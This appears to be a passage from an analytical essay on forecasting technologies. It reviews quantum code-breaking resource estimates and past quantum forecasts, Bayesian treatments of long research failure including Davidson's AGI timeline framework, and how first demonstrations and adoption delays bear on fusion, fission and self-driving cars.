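| February 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture*, denser codes | Under 100,000 | 1 month |
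| October 2026 | Alice & Bob, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| November 2026 | Improved circuits on Gidney's 2025 hardware | 1 million | 2.66 days |

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, got the estimate below a million qubits by combining several recent ideas, including more compact storage for idle qubits and a way to prepare the special states that some operations consume using fewer resources. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) lists these ideas, then uses a language model to search for circuits that need fewer resources. The figure of 2.66 days in the last row comes from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026).

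The fall from 20 million qubits to one million overstates the progress, because the smaller machine runs for longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design, 5 million for Gidney's 2025 design and 2.7 million for the best comparable design in late 2026. Most of the twentyfold reduction in qubits therefore came from running the machine for longer. This was still very useful, because a machine with a million qubits is much easier to imagine building than one with 20 million.

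The estimates below 100,000 depend on better hardware as well as better theory. Pappalardo and others at the French company Alice & Bob describe the smallest design in the table in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Cat qubits almost never suffer one of the two basic kinds of error, the bit flip, so most of the correction can go to the other kind. The design assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it goes only an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives about 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048, using neutral atoms that the machine can move around. (The 10,000 in its title is not for RSA-2048.)

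A quantum computer with fewer qubits is not always easier to build, so qubit counts indicate little about a design's difficulty unless the hardware assumptions stay the same. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design requires each qubit to connect to ten others, including some that are not its neighbours on a flat chip. This might make it harder to build with low error rates than a larger device with simpler wiring. The paper's preferred design for breaking a different kind of encryption is a flat chip with half a million qubits.

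Even with assumptions held constant, theory accounts for much of the narrowing of the gap between the number of qubits available and the number needed for code-breaking. In 2019 Google's best machine had 53 qubits, and code-breaking was estimated to need 20 million, about 380,000 times as many. Helios has 98, and the estimate is now about a million, about 10,000 times as many. Theory reduced the gap by a factor of 20 and the increase in qubits reduced it by a factor of about two, not counting improvements in the qubits' quality.

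A threat to encryption could also come from outside quantum computing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum*, AI companies disclosed findings about cryptography to US agencies in December 2026, but the agencies said the findings posed no immediate, widespread threat.

### How the forecasts have done

| Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | US roadmap: repeated correction of a logical qubit by 2007 | About 14 years late |
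| 2002–04 | US roadmap: 50 qubits by 2012 | Five to seven years late |
| 2003 | Caves: a scalable machine that can factor 15, 2013–18 | At least six years late |
| 2003 | Caves: a useful simulator, 2023–33 | Probably met in 2026 |
| 2003 | Caves: a general-purpose computer in 2053 | Open |
| 2003 | Gea-Banacloche: a 100-qubit simulator possible, 2013–18 | About three years late |
| 2003 | Gea-Banacloche: no large code-breaking machine | Open |
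| 2010s | Kalai: good error correction is out of reach | Wrong for small codes |
| 2014 | Dyakonov: no useful machine in the foreseeable future | Open, but he was wrong about earlier steps |
| 2019 | US National Academies: RSA-2048 very unlikely to fall within a decade | Open, and probably right |
| 2019 | Global Risk Institute survey: half of experts think RSA-2048 likely to fall by 2035 | Open |
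| 2020 | Sevilla and Riedel: under 5% chance of fault tolerance before 2026 | Right by their measure |
| 2020 | Sevilla and Riedel: under 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 | Open |

How accurate Caves's forecast for his first machine was depends on what he meant by "scalable". Experimenters had already factored 15 with a small quantum device before the debate, so he must have meant something more. Nobody showed that a larger code could make a logical qubit more reliable in the way the theorem predicts until 2024, six years after the end of his range. If the machine also has to factor 15 with full error correction, the delay is longer.

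His second estimate has done better. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the company Qedma reported simulating the physics of materials on up to 74 qubits, in a case where several leading methods on ordinary computers gave inconsistent answers. They reduced the effect of errors with software rather than full error correction, which Caves had not required of a simulator, and the result falls well within his range. A stricter judge might wait for a simulation that a chemist or an engineer would pay for, but the range runs until 2033.

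Gea-Banacloche's date for 100 qubits was also fairly accurate, since IBM introduced a 127-qubit processor in 2021. His belief that people would abandon vulnerable encryption within 20 or 30 years looks less accurate. Twenty-three years later, RSA is still in wide use, and Pappalardo and colleagues are urging an immediate switch.

The US government's roadmap set shorter deadlines than Caves did, and experimenters missed them by a similar or larger margin. Its expert panel wanted experimenters to encode a logical qubit and correct it repeatedly by 2007, which they first did convincingly around 2021. The panel's goal of 50 qubits by 2012 was reached in 2017, if IBM's announcement of a prototype counts, or in 2019, when Google used 53 qubits in an experiment. These were goals more than predictions, but a reader who took them as predictions would have been too optimistic about both.

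Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, mocked the 50-qubit goal in 2014, when typical experiments used three to five qubits. He thought going from 5 to 50 presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties, but experimenters did it within about five years. His deeper objection was that the threshold theorem rests on assumptions that no physical operation satisfies exactly. He wanted theorists to state how precisely each assumption had to hold, and challenged them to list every operation needed to store a single qubit with imperfect equipment, so that anyone could test the procedure on a personal computer.

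The challenge was fair, and others have since met it. Lavasani and colleagues list the operations in their storage experiment, simulate them with realistic noise, and compare the simulation with the machine. Dyakonov also worried that a large quantum computer and its control equipment would behave chaotically. Machines of about 100 qubits do not, but he was thinking of machines with thousands or millions of qubits, and nobody has tested those yet.

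The mathematician Gil Kalai predicted more specifically that errors in a quantum computer would be correlated in ways that defeat error correction, so that even good small codes would be out of reach. The results from Google and Quantinuum are strong evidence against this. In the distance-7 experiment on Helios, errors in one round of checks were correlated only with errors in the same or adjacent rounds, and the logical error rate fell about as quickly as expected from theory. Larger machines could still show a new kind of correlated error, but a sceptic would have to explain why there is no sign of it yet.

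Sevilla and Riedel avoided arguments about principle and extrapolated the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines. They combined the two into "generalized logical qubits", which is roughly the number of logical qubits a machine could support at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, each one takes about 4,000 physical qubits. At 0.01% it takes 900. They gave a 90% range of early 2026 to early 2033 for the first generalized logical qubit, and mid-2039 to mid-2058 for the 4,100 they thought necessary to break RSA-2048. (Their conclusion gives 2024 in place of 2026, but the abstract and the results section both say 2026.)

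By this measure, Helios scores only 0.02 at an error rate of 0.1% and about 0.1 at 0.01%, although the forecast covered only superconducting machines, and Helios is not one. The forecast was right that the first milestone was unlikely before 2026. But Sevilla and Riedel described that milestone as proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and most people would say that Google made good progress towards this in 2024 with a machine that scores far below 1. Their measure requires an error rate low enough for an enormous calculation, which is a demanding standard for a proof of concept.

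The forecast for RSA-2048 has a different weakness, which is that it extrapolates the hardware but treats the resources needed to break the code as fixed. Pappalardo and colleagues need 1,433 logical qubits instead of 4,100. On Sevilla and Riedel's median path, the number of logical qubits doubles about every 20 months between 2030 and 2050, so this change alone would bring the median date forward by about two and a half years. The denser codes matter more, because the cat-qubit design uses about 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, while Sevilla and Riedel's formula would require about 2,300 at the same error rate. If hardware like that works, the probability of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 is clearly higher than 5%.

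The National Academies wrote in 2019 that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within ten years would be "highly unexpected". That still looks right, because the fault-tolerant computer that IBM plans for 2029 is supposed to have about 200 logical qubits, a small fraction of the 1,433. In the Global Risk Institute's survey the same year, 22.7% of experts thought a machine able to break RSA-2048 was likely or highly likely by 2030, and 50% thought so by 2035. Those who thought it likely by 2030 will probably turn out to be wrong. The 50% is a share of experts and doesn't mean that they collectively gave a 50% chance by 2035, since those who did not call it likely may have put the odds at 40% or at 1%.

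DARPA's 2033 date is for a utility-scale machine, which may or may not be able to break codes. The agency started its benchmarking programme in 2024, and IBM expects to deliver its own fault-tolerant system four years before the deadline, according to Gibson (2026) in *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer*. IBM, Atom Computing, Diraq and IonQ entered the programme's final stage in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*. Their qubits are, respectively, superconducting circuits, neutral atoms, electrons in silicon and trapped ions. A flaw in one type of qubit need not affect the others, but all four require error correction on a scale that nobody has tried, so their chances of success are far from independent.

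## What does a long record of failure show?

By 2026, fusion researchers had worked for about 70 years without building a power station, and AI researchers for about as long without building AGI, at least by the stricter definitions. A sceptic might conclude that these goals are probably out of reach, while an enthusiast might reply that each failure rules out a wrong approach and so makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Both conclusions can be correct at once.

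### Eight drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine someone looking for a letter. Her assistant puts 80% of her letters in her desk and the rest somewhere else. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. She opens one drawer after another and finds nothing.

Let L₀ be the chance at the start that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers, and i the number she has found empty. Each drawer starts with a chance of L₀/n. Finding i of them empty removes iL₀/n from the total, and Bayes' rule scales up whatever is left:

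Chance that the letter is in the desk = (n − i)L₀ / (n − iL₀)

Chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

The table gives the results for her search and for a search by someone who was certain from the start that the letter was in the desk.

| Empty drawers | In the desk (80% at the start) | In the next drawer | In the desk (certain at the start) | In the next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
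| 0 | 80% | 10% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 100% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

In the first search, each empty drawer lowers the overall chance of finding the letter, as the sceptic says, but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer, as the enthusiast says. Someone deciding whether to pay for one more attempt should use the chance for the next drawer, while someone judging whether the goal is achievable at all should use the overall chance.

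People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two questions each, one about the desk and one about an equivalent problem in which a traveller waits for a late bus that may have stopped running. One question was about the overall chance and the other about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Only 12 students said that the overall chance falls and the short-term chance rises, and none of those asked for numbers got all three right. About two-thirds of the answers treated one of the two chances as fixed. One student said the chance for the desk was "80%, and that's it!" Others kept 10% for every drawer, however many were already empty. Forecasters can make the same mistakes by ignoring a field's failures or by overlooking that it has fewer options left to try.

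### When failure leaves hope intact

In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. A thief smashes the first five without finding it, and Holmes smashes the last. Since Holmes never doubted that the pearl was in one of the busts, the failures could not reduce his confidence, and each one made the next bust more likely to contain it. Someone who had initially given his theory only a 50% chance would, after five failures, have put the chance of finding the pearl in the last bust at one in seven.

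A sound existence proof, with a method that people could copy, puts a forecaster in Holmes's position, because that method works however many others have failed. But the forecaster must be certain that the proof is sound. In the desk problem, someone who starts out 99% sure that the object is in the desk is still 93% sure after finding seven drawers empty, while someone who starts out 95% sure drops to 70%.

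Many existence proofs also leave open whether people can use the method. Falk and colleagues wrote another version of the problem in which the letter is certainly in the desk, but two of the desk's ten drawers are locked. The chance that the letter is in one of the eight unlocked drawers again starts at 80% and falls to 67% and then 33% as the search fails. The Sun's way of confining its fuel is like a locked drawer, because it depends on enormous gravity that people can't reproduce. Years of failure with other methods can therefore still count against fusion power.

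(The locked drawers made the problem much easier. In a later survey of 109 students, 56% of the answers to this version were correct. None of the students then solved the bus problem, although the reasoning is the same.)

### An unknown number of drawers

The desk problem is hard to apply to research mainly because nobody knows how many drawers, or possible approaches, there are to check. Szilard's search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction was fairly close to the desk problem, because only about 90 elements were known. There is no complete list of possible designs for a fusion reactor or a thinking machine.

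Suppose a letter is certainly in a desk, but the desk is equally likely to have 8 drawers or 80. The chance that the letter is in the first drawer is about 7%. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the next one has risen to 13%. If that drawer is empty too, the desk must be the large one, and the chance for the ninth drawer is only 1.4%. The searcher is still certain that the letter is there, but she now expects a much longer search. Similarly, repeated failure can undermine any predicted date for a technology even when an existence proof shows that the technology is possible.

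A research approach that failed because the materials were poor or the theory was incomplete can also be worth trying again, since it may succeed decades later. Falk and colleagues discuss a related case, an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random every time. With each failed look, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, though more slowly than for the careful searcher, and the chance of finding it on the next look falls too. After seven looks, the first chance is 61% and the second is 7.6%, down from 10%.

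### A wait that never gets shorter

If the professor is certain that the letter is in the desk, her chance of finding it is one in eight on every look, however long she has been searching. Her hazard rate is constant. If a technology has a constant hazard rate of about 2.3% a year, the median remaining wait stays at 30 years until the technology arrives, as in the old saying that fusion is always 30 years away.

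Physicists do something similar with radioactive atoms. An atom of promethium-145 has an even chance of decaying in the next 18 years or so, whether it formed yesterday or a century ago, and nobody faults physicists for repeating the same figure.

A consistent forecast can still be wrong. If the median wait was 30 years at the start, the chance of going 70 years without arrival was 0.5^(70/30), or about 20%. That is some evidence against the forecast, but events with a 20% chance are common. The table gives the chance of 70 years of failure under other hazard rates.

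| Chance of arrival each year | Median wait | Chance of 70 years without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 0.06% |
| 2.3% | 30 years | 20% |
| 1% | 69 years | 49% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 93% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% |

Seventy years of failure almost rule out the top row but barely distinguish between the last two. A long record of failure is good evidence that a technology was not easy, but it barely helps us judge whether the technology will take another two hundred years or another two thousand. *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), an essay on AI forecasting, made the same point by imagining that a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives.

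Fusion also differs from promethium in that its hazard rate is unknown. Physicists know the rate for a promethium atom because they have measured the decay of vast numbers of identical atoms. There is no comparable sample of fusion programmes, so a forecaster has to be unsure of the rate and should revise it as the years pass. Suppose she starts out thinking that median waits of 30 and 300 years are equally likely. After 70 years without arrival, she should give the 300-year wait about an 81% chance, and her estimate of the chance of arrival in the next year should have fallen from 1.3% to 0.6%. If she still says "30 years", she needs some other reason, such as experimental progress that makes up for the failures.

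### Laplace's rule

To revise a hazard rate in this way, the forecaster needs a prior over the possible rates. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After N failures and no successes, this prior gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used the rule as a starting point for forecasting AGI. His definition of AGI adds the condition that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year she learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what she should believe in 2021.

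By the end of 2020 she would have counted 64 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time, because the rule always gives the first attempt a 50% chance, whether it lasts a month or a decade. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

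### Davidson's framework

Davidson kept the idea of repeated attempts, which he calls trials, but let the forecaster choose the chance that the first one succeeds. He calls this the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how strongly the forecaster holds her original opinion. The name comes from treating her prior as a record of earlier trials. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 and sees 100 failures. Her estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 because he thinks they produce reasonably sized revisions.

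The first-trial probability matters far more. To estimate it, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. He thought the most informative comparison was with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out failed projects, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

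He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, which suggested an upper limit of about 1/130 a year, and how often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures, which suggested about 1/170. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Feasibility helps to decide which technologies belong in the comparison, but the dates come from how long those technologies took.

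A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the estimates rose to 8% and 15%. He initially gave the three versions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and revised these weights to account for the failures up to 2020. His central estimate was about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

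### When "impossible" gains weight

Davidson's most surprising result is that a lower first-trial probability can produce a more optimistic forecast. He described it in a comment on the report's forum summary by Open Philanthropy, the research funder where he worked. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of success on the first trial at 50%. According to Davidson, by 2020 she should be 92% sure that AGI is impossible, though a direct calculation with 64 yearly trials gives 94%. If she starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, she should be only 29% sure.

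The table extends the example to other first-trial probabilities, using one virtual success and yearly trials.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 if AGI is certainly possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020, from 20% in 1956 | Chance by 2036 with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 92% | 1.6% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
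| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, if AGI is possible, it had only a 1 in 65 chance of not arriving by 2020, so its absence is strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries, if it is possible at all, is not surprised by its absence, so her weight on "impossible" hardly changes. In the last column, the chance of AGI by 2036 is highest for a first-trial probability of about 1/50, because higher values shift too much weight to "impossible" and lower values make AGI less likely to arrive by then even if it is possible.

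The same record of failure can justify near-certainty that a technology is impossible if the forecaster expected success soon, but almost no change of mind if they expected it to take much longer. The argument that decades of failure show AGI to be impossible therefore relies on the early optimists' belief that it would be quick. If the optimists underestimated the difficulty, the argument is much weaker.

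A long record of failure raises the probability that a breakthrough is impossible, but an existence proof lowers the probability we start from. Davidson cites the human brain as a reason to keep that initial probability small. It has to be very small to stay small, though, because under Laplace's rule even 1% in 1956 would have grown to about 40% by 2020.

### What counts as a first trial?

Critics of the framework object that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Nobody made a self-contained attempt in 1956, failed, and started again in 1957 with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so the chance should be close to zero at first and rise as they develop what was missing. Even Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament, which looks like a series of trials because he tested one carbonised plant fibre after another, came after decades of work on electricity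 and lamps. Without that work, an inventor in ancient Greece would have had no chance.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He replies that a forecaster who thinks the early years were hopeless can start counting later than 1956, or use a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. He simulated such a model, adjusted to give the same chance of success in the first 100 years as the simpler model. Its yearly chance started much lower, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

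His best reply is that the framework does not need trials. The formula also describes a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution directly. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of starting and a 50% chance within about 300. Dividing the time into months instead of years does not change the forecast, as long as the forecaster lowers the first-trial probability to match.

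This answers the complaint about meaning, but it shows how much depends on judgement. The 25% comes from Davidson's view of a short list of technologies, and someone who chose a different list could reasonably have said 10% or 50%. He argues that a differently shaped distribution with the same inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument is not conclusive.

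The agreement between his models also depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. Suppose a forecaster using Laplace's rule knows that AGI still requires solving three independent problems, each unsolved after 64 years of work. Her probability for AGI by 2036 is then 0.2³, or 0.8%, instead of 20%. If she knows that researchers have recently solved most of the problems that had blocked them, her probability should be much higher than the framework gives.

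A commenter on Open Philanthropy's summary made a different objection, that Davidson may have counted the failures twice. We know AGI is a very ambitious goal partly because nobody has achieved it. If he lowered the first-trial probability because the goal is ambitious, and then lowered the forecast again because of 64 years of failure, he used some of the same evidence both times. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious even in 1956, since it would allow machines to do nearly all human work. But he accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of first-trial probability, in which case his range was too low.

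### The 8% in 2026

Davidson calculated in 2021 that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, largely because fewer years would be left. Using 4.6% as a forecast today would be a mistake, because Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can do out of his framework. A year without AGI therefore counts as the same failure whether AI progressed dramatically or not at all. Davidson listed this as a weakness and presented his figure as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence.

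In 2021 he expected that adjustment to lower the near-term figures, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. AI has since improved so quickly, in areas from programming to mathematical research, that the adjustment now clearly raises them. A forecaster who gave only a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 would be ignoring the most informative evidence she has.

His assumptions about investment also look cautious. In his central case, spending on computing for the largest single training run rises from about $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion by 2036. Leading AI companies already spend many times that on computing each year, though not on a single run. In the version that counts trials by computing power, raising assumed 2036 spending from $100 million to $100 billion increased the chance of AGI by that year from 11% to 20%.

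Davidson's narrower claim about failure has held up better. He argued that the lack of AGI by 2020 could not by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A forecaster with a much lower estimate needed either a reason to have expected in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries, or evidence about the state of AI research.

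## What does a first demonstration add?

A demonstration provides evidence that neither a feasibility argument nor a record of failure can, because it also tests for obstacles that nobody thought of. Spitzer's Model C stellarator fell far short of its target temperature because plasma leaked in ways that his theory left out, and he could not have predicted this by calculating more carefully with the same theory. Davidson's framework nevertheless treats a year in which somebody demonstrates part of a technology the same as a year in which nothing happens.

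Suppose a machine has two parts. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an unknown obstacle blocks the first part and, independently, a 30% chance that one blocks the second. The chance that nothing blocks the machine is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If somebody demonstrates the first part, the chance rises to 70%, and it cannot go higher until somebody tests the second part.

A demonstration also shows how large the remaining gap is. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced about 45 kilowatts of electricity in 1951, and less than five years later each reactor at the first full-scale nuclear power station produced about 1,300 times as much. The Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack worn by one person, flew for 21 seconds. A half-hour flight would be only 86 times as long, but no rocket belt has achieved one. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how fast performance can improve, which can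 be measured by comparing the first demonstration with a second.

### Brooks's rule

In the 2018 IEEE Spectrum article *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks judges how soon a new technology will be available by how much practical experience people have with it. By his rule, a technology that nobody has demonstrated even in a laboratory is a long way off, whatever the physics suggests. If it exists only as prototypes, it is still distant. If people already use versions of it at scale and it needs only gradual refinement, it may be available fairly soon, provided there is demand for it.

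By this standard Brooks considered reusable rockets fairly easy. SpaceX's Falcon steers its descent with a type of fin from the 1950s, and another company's rocket had taken off and landed vertically in the 1990s. He was much more doubtful about the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through a nearly airless tube at close to the speed of sound. No single part looked too hard, but engineers would have had to develop most of the parts from scratch, including a way to rescue people from a capsule stuck a hundred kilometres from a station.

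The rule is a good default, but the uranium bomb was an exception. In 1940 nobody had achieved even a chain reaction, and the bomb was ready five years later. The rule also doesn't account for progress within a stage. Brooks described fusion power as "barely closer to realization" than when the idea was new, although the best triple product had risen about ten-thousandfold.

### The aeroplane and the rocket belt

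In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares the Wrights' Flyer with the Rocket Belt, two machines that looked like expensive toys. The Flyer covered about 200 metres, and six years later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt led to nothing comparable. Evans argues that people could have seen the difference at the time, because there was a clear way to improve the Flyer, while the Belt had already reached a physical limit. It burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so by his estimate a half-hour flight would take nearly two tonnes.

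The limit is far worse than that, because the machine also has to lift the fuel it hasn't burned yet. If 21 seconds of flight uses a sixth of the take-off weight, which is roughly right for the Belt and its pilot, every extra 21 seconds multiplies the necessary take-off weight by 1.2. For a five-minute flight, the machine would have to weigh about 13 times as much at take-off as at landing, and for half an hour, about six million times as much.

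Evans's contrast implies that a forecaster should judge a demonstration by asking what limited its performance and what would have to change for it to improve enough. The Flyer needed better engines, structures and controls, which people already knew how to work on, while the Belt needed a fuel with many times the energy. If nobody can identify the necessary change, the demonstration is weak evidence that a product will follow. Evans also points out that citing the ridicule of the Wrights proves nothing, since people have ridiculed many failures too.

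Sometimes the right response to a demonstration is to wait. Evans says anyone who tried the virtual-reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s could have predicted that faster chips would eventually make them useful, but that this was a reason to work on something else for twenty years.

### From invention to widespread use

The best measurements of these delays for energy come from Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*. They traced 13 technologies from invention to widespread use. They generally dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, so the delays they measured start at about the first demonstration. They counted a technology as widespread once the number in use (or installed capacity, for power generation) reached 20% of its peak. For technologies that were still growing, they used the latest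 figure as the peak.

| Group | Technologies | Median years to market | Median years from market to widespread use | Median total | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of product | 4 | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 22–69 |
| Replacements for existing products | 5 | 10 | 15 | 27 | 20–32 |
| Electricity generation | 4 | 24 | 19 | 43 | 39–55 |
| All | 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 | 20–69 |

The mean total is about 36 years. The fastest technology was the flat-screen LCD television, and the slowest was the car, at 69 years. Gross and colleagues found the car's total surprising, but much of it results from their definition. The car's count ends in 1954, when Americans owned 53 million household vehicles, because that was the first year the number reached 20% of the 258 million they owned in 2014. The same definition shortens the totals for young technologies. LED bulbs have a total of only 24 years,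 but they made up just 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes at the end of that period.

These delays apply only to technologies that succeeded, because Gross and colleagues left out failures. A forecaster should therefore use them to estimate the second factor in the formula, the chance that a feasible technology arrives by a given date. The resulting estimate will be somewhat optimistic, since a feasible technology can still fail in the market. The electricity sample also has only four technologies, and a European restriction on burning gas for power delayed one of them, the combined-cycle gas turbine, by 15 years.

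Even so, the figures are a useful check on fusion forecasts. If we generously count the National Ignition Facility's 2022 shot as the invention of a fusion power source, a delay of 39 to 55 years would put widespread use between 2061 and 2077. Fusion could first supply power to the grid much earlier. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports similar International Energy Agency estimates for emerging clean technologies, which range from 18 to more than 100 years between first prototype and a 1% share of the first country's market.

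A technology can also work well and still spread slowly. Brooks gives the example of IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses that engineers had fully defined by 1996. In 2014, 99% of internet traffic still used the old system. The IEA notes that conflicting incentives between landlords and tenants hold back the use of proven building materials.

### Fission after the first reactor

Nuclear fission is the most encouraging precedent for a new source of power, because electricity followed so soon after the first reactor.

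| Date | Reactor | Result | Years since the first reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Chicago Pile-1 | A self-sustaining chain reaction | 0 |
| September 1948 | X-10, Tennessee | Enough electricity for a light bulb | 6 |
| December 1951 | EBR-I, Idaho | About 45 kilowatts | 9 |
| June 1954 | Obninsk, Soviet Union | About 5 megawatts, sent to a grid | 11.5 |
| August 1956 | Calder Hall, England | 60 megawatts per reactor | 14 |

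*History of Nuclear power plants* gives an earlier date for X-10's first electricity than for EBR-I's, though many accounts call EBR-I the first reactor to generate electricity. EBR-I was the first to produce a useful amount. According to the American Nuclear Society's *60 years ago in Idaho*, it lit four 200-watt bulbs on its first day, and the laboratory's director logged a rough figure of 45 kilowatts that day. The Idaho National Laboratory reports that it lit its whole building the next day. The capacities of the last two plants come from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials*, and the European Nuclear Society dates Calder Hall's grid connection to 27 August 1956.

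Output per reactor grew about 110-fold between EBR-I and Obninsk, then 12-fold in the next two years. A forecaster who extended the second rate would have expected reactors of about 8,600 megawatts by early 1961, roughly five times as large as any that exist today, but growth slowed sharply. IAEA's *From Obninsk Beyond* (2004) reports that Obninsk could supply 2,000 homes and that a typical modern reactor supplied about 400,000. Output therefore grew 200-fold in half a century, and most of the increase came after 1956. An early rate of improvement helps forecast the next few years, but extending it over decades can produce large errors.

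Fission had two advantages that fusion lacks. The first reactor already did the hard part, keeping a reaction going without outside energy, and engineers had decades of experience turning heat into electricity with steam. Governments also wanted reactors for weapons. Even so, Gross and colleagues count 39 years for nuclear power, from 1941 to 1980, when France's capacity reached a fifth of its peak.

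### Self-driving cars

According to Brooks, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues ran an autonomous van on a public highway in about 1986. Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. When Brooks wrote in 2018, Waymo had only recently begun testing cars without a safety driver near Phoenix, Arizona. It opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020, about 34 years after the van's highway drive.

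Dickmanns's van showed that a computer could steer in traffic lanes, but a taxi also has to cope with rare events such as temporary road signs and blocked lanes. A short demonstration can reveal little about these. If a machine completes n trials without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A car that drives 1,000 miles without a crash could still average three crashes per 1,000 miles. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive roughly 240 million miles without a fatal accident.

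Waymo (2026) reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. That is enough driving to measure the rate of serious-injury crashes but not to settle the rate of fatal ones, which are much rarer.

Waymo's paid service then grew quickly, from 50,000 trips per week in May 2024 (The Star, *Waymo’s robotaxis make 50,000 trips per week in the US*, 2024) to 100,000 about three months later (Human Progress, *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May*). It reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). The first doubling took about three months and the last took eleven. In September 2026 the service reached its 14th city (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

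Brooks was right that progress would be slower than enthusiasts thought and that self-driving cars would start in restricted areas. He also expected cities to give them separate lanes or whole roads, but Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with human drivers. Given half a million rides a week, Evans seems to have been too pessimistic in suggesting in 2020 that the methods of the time might fall just short of success and leave the industry waiting for a new invention.

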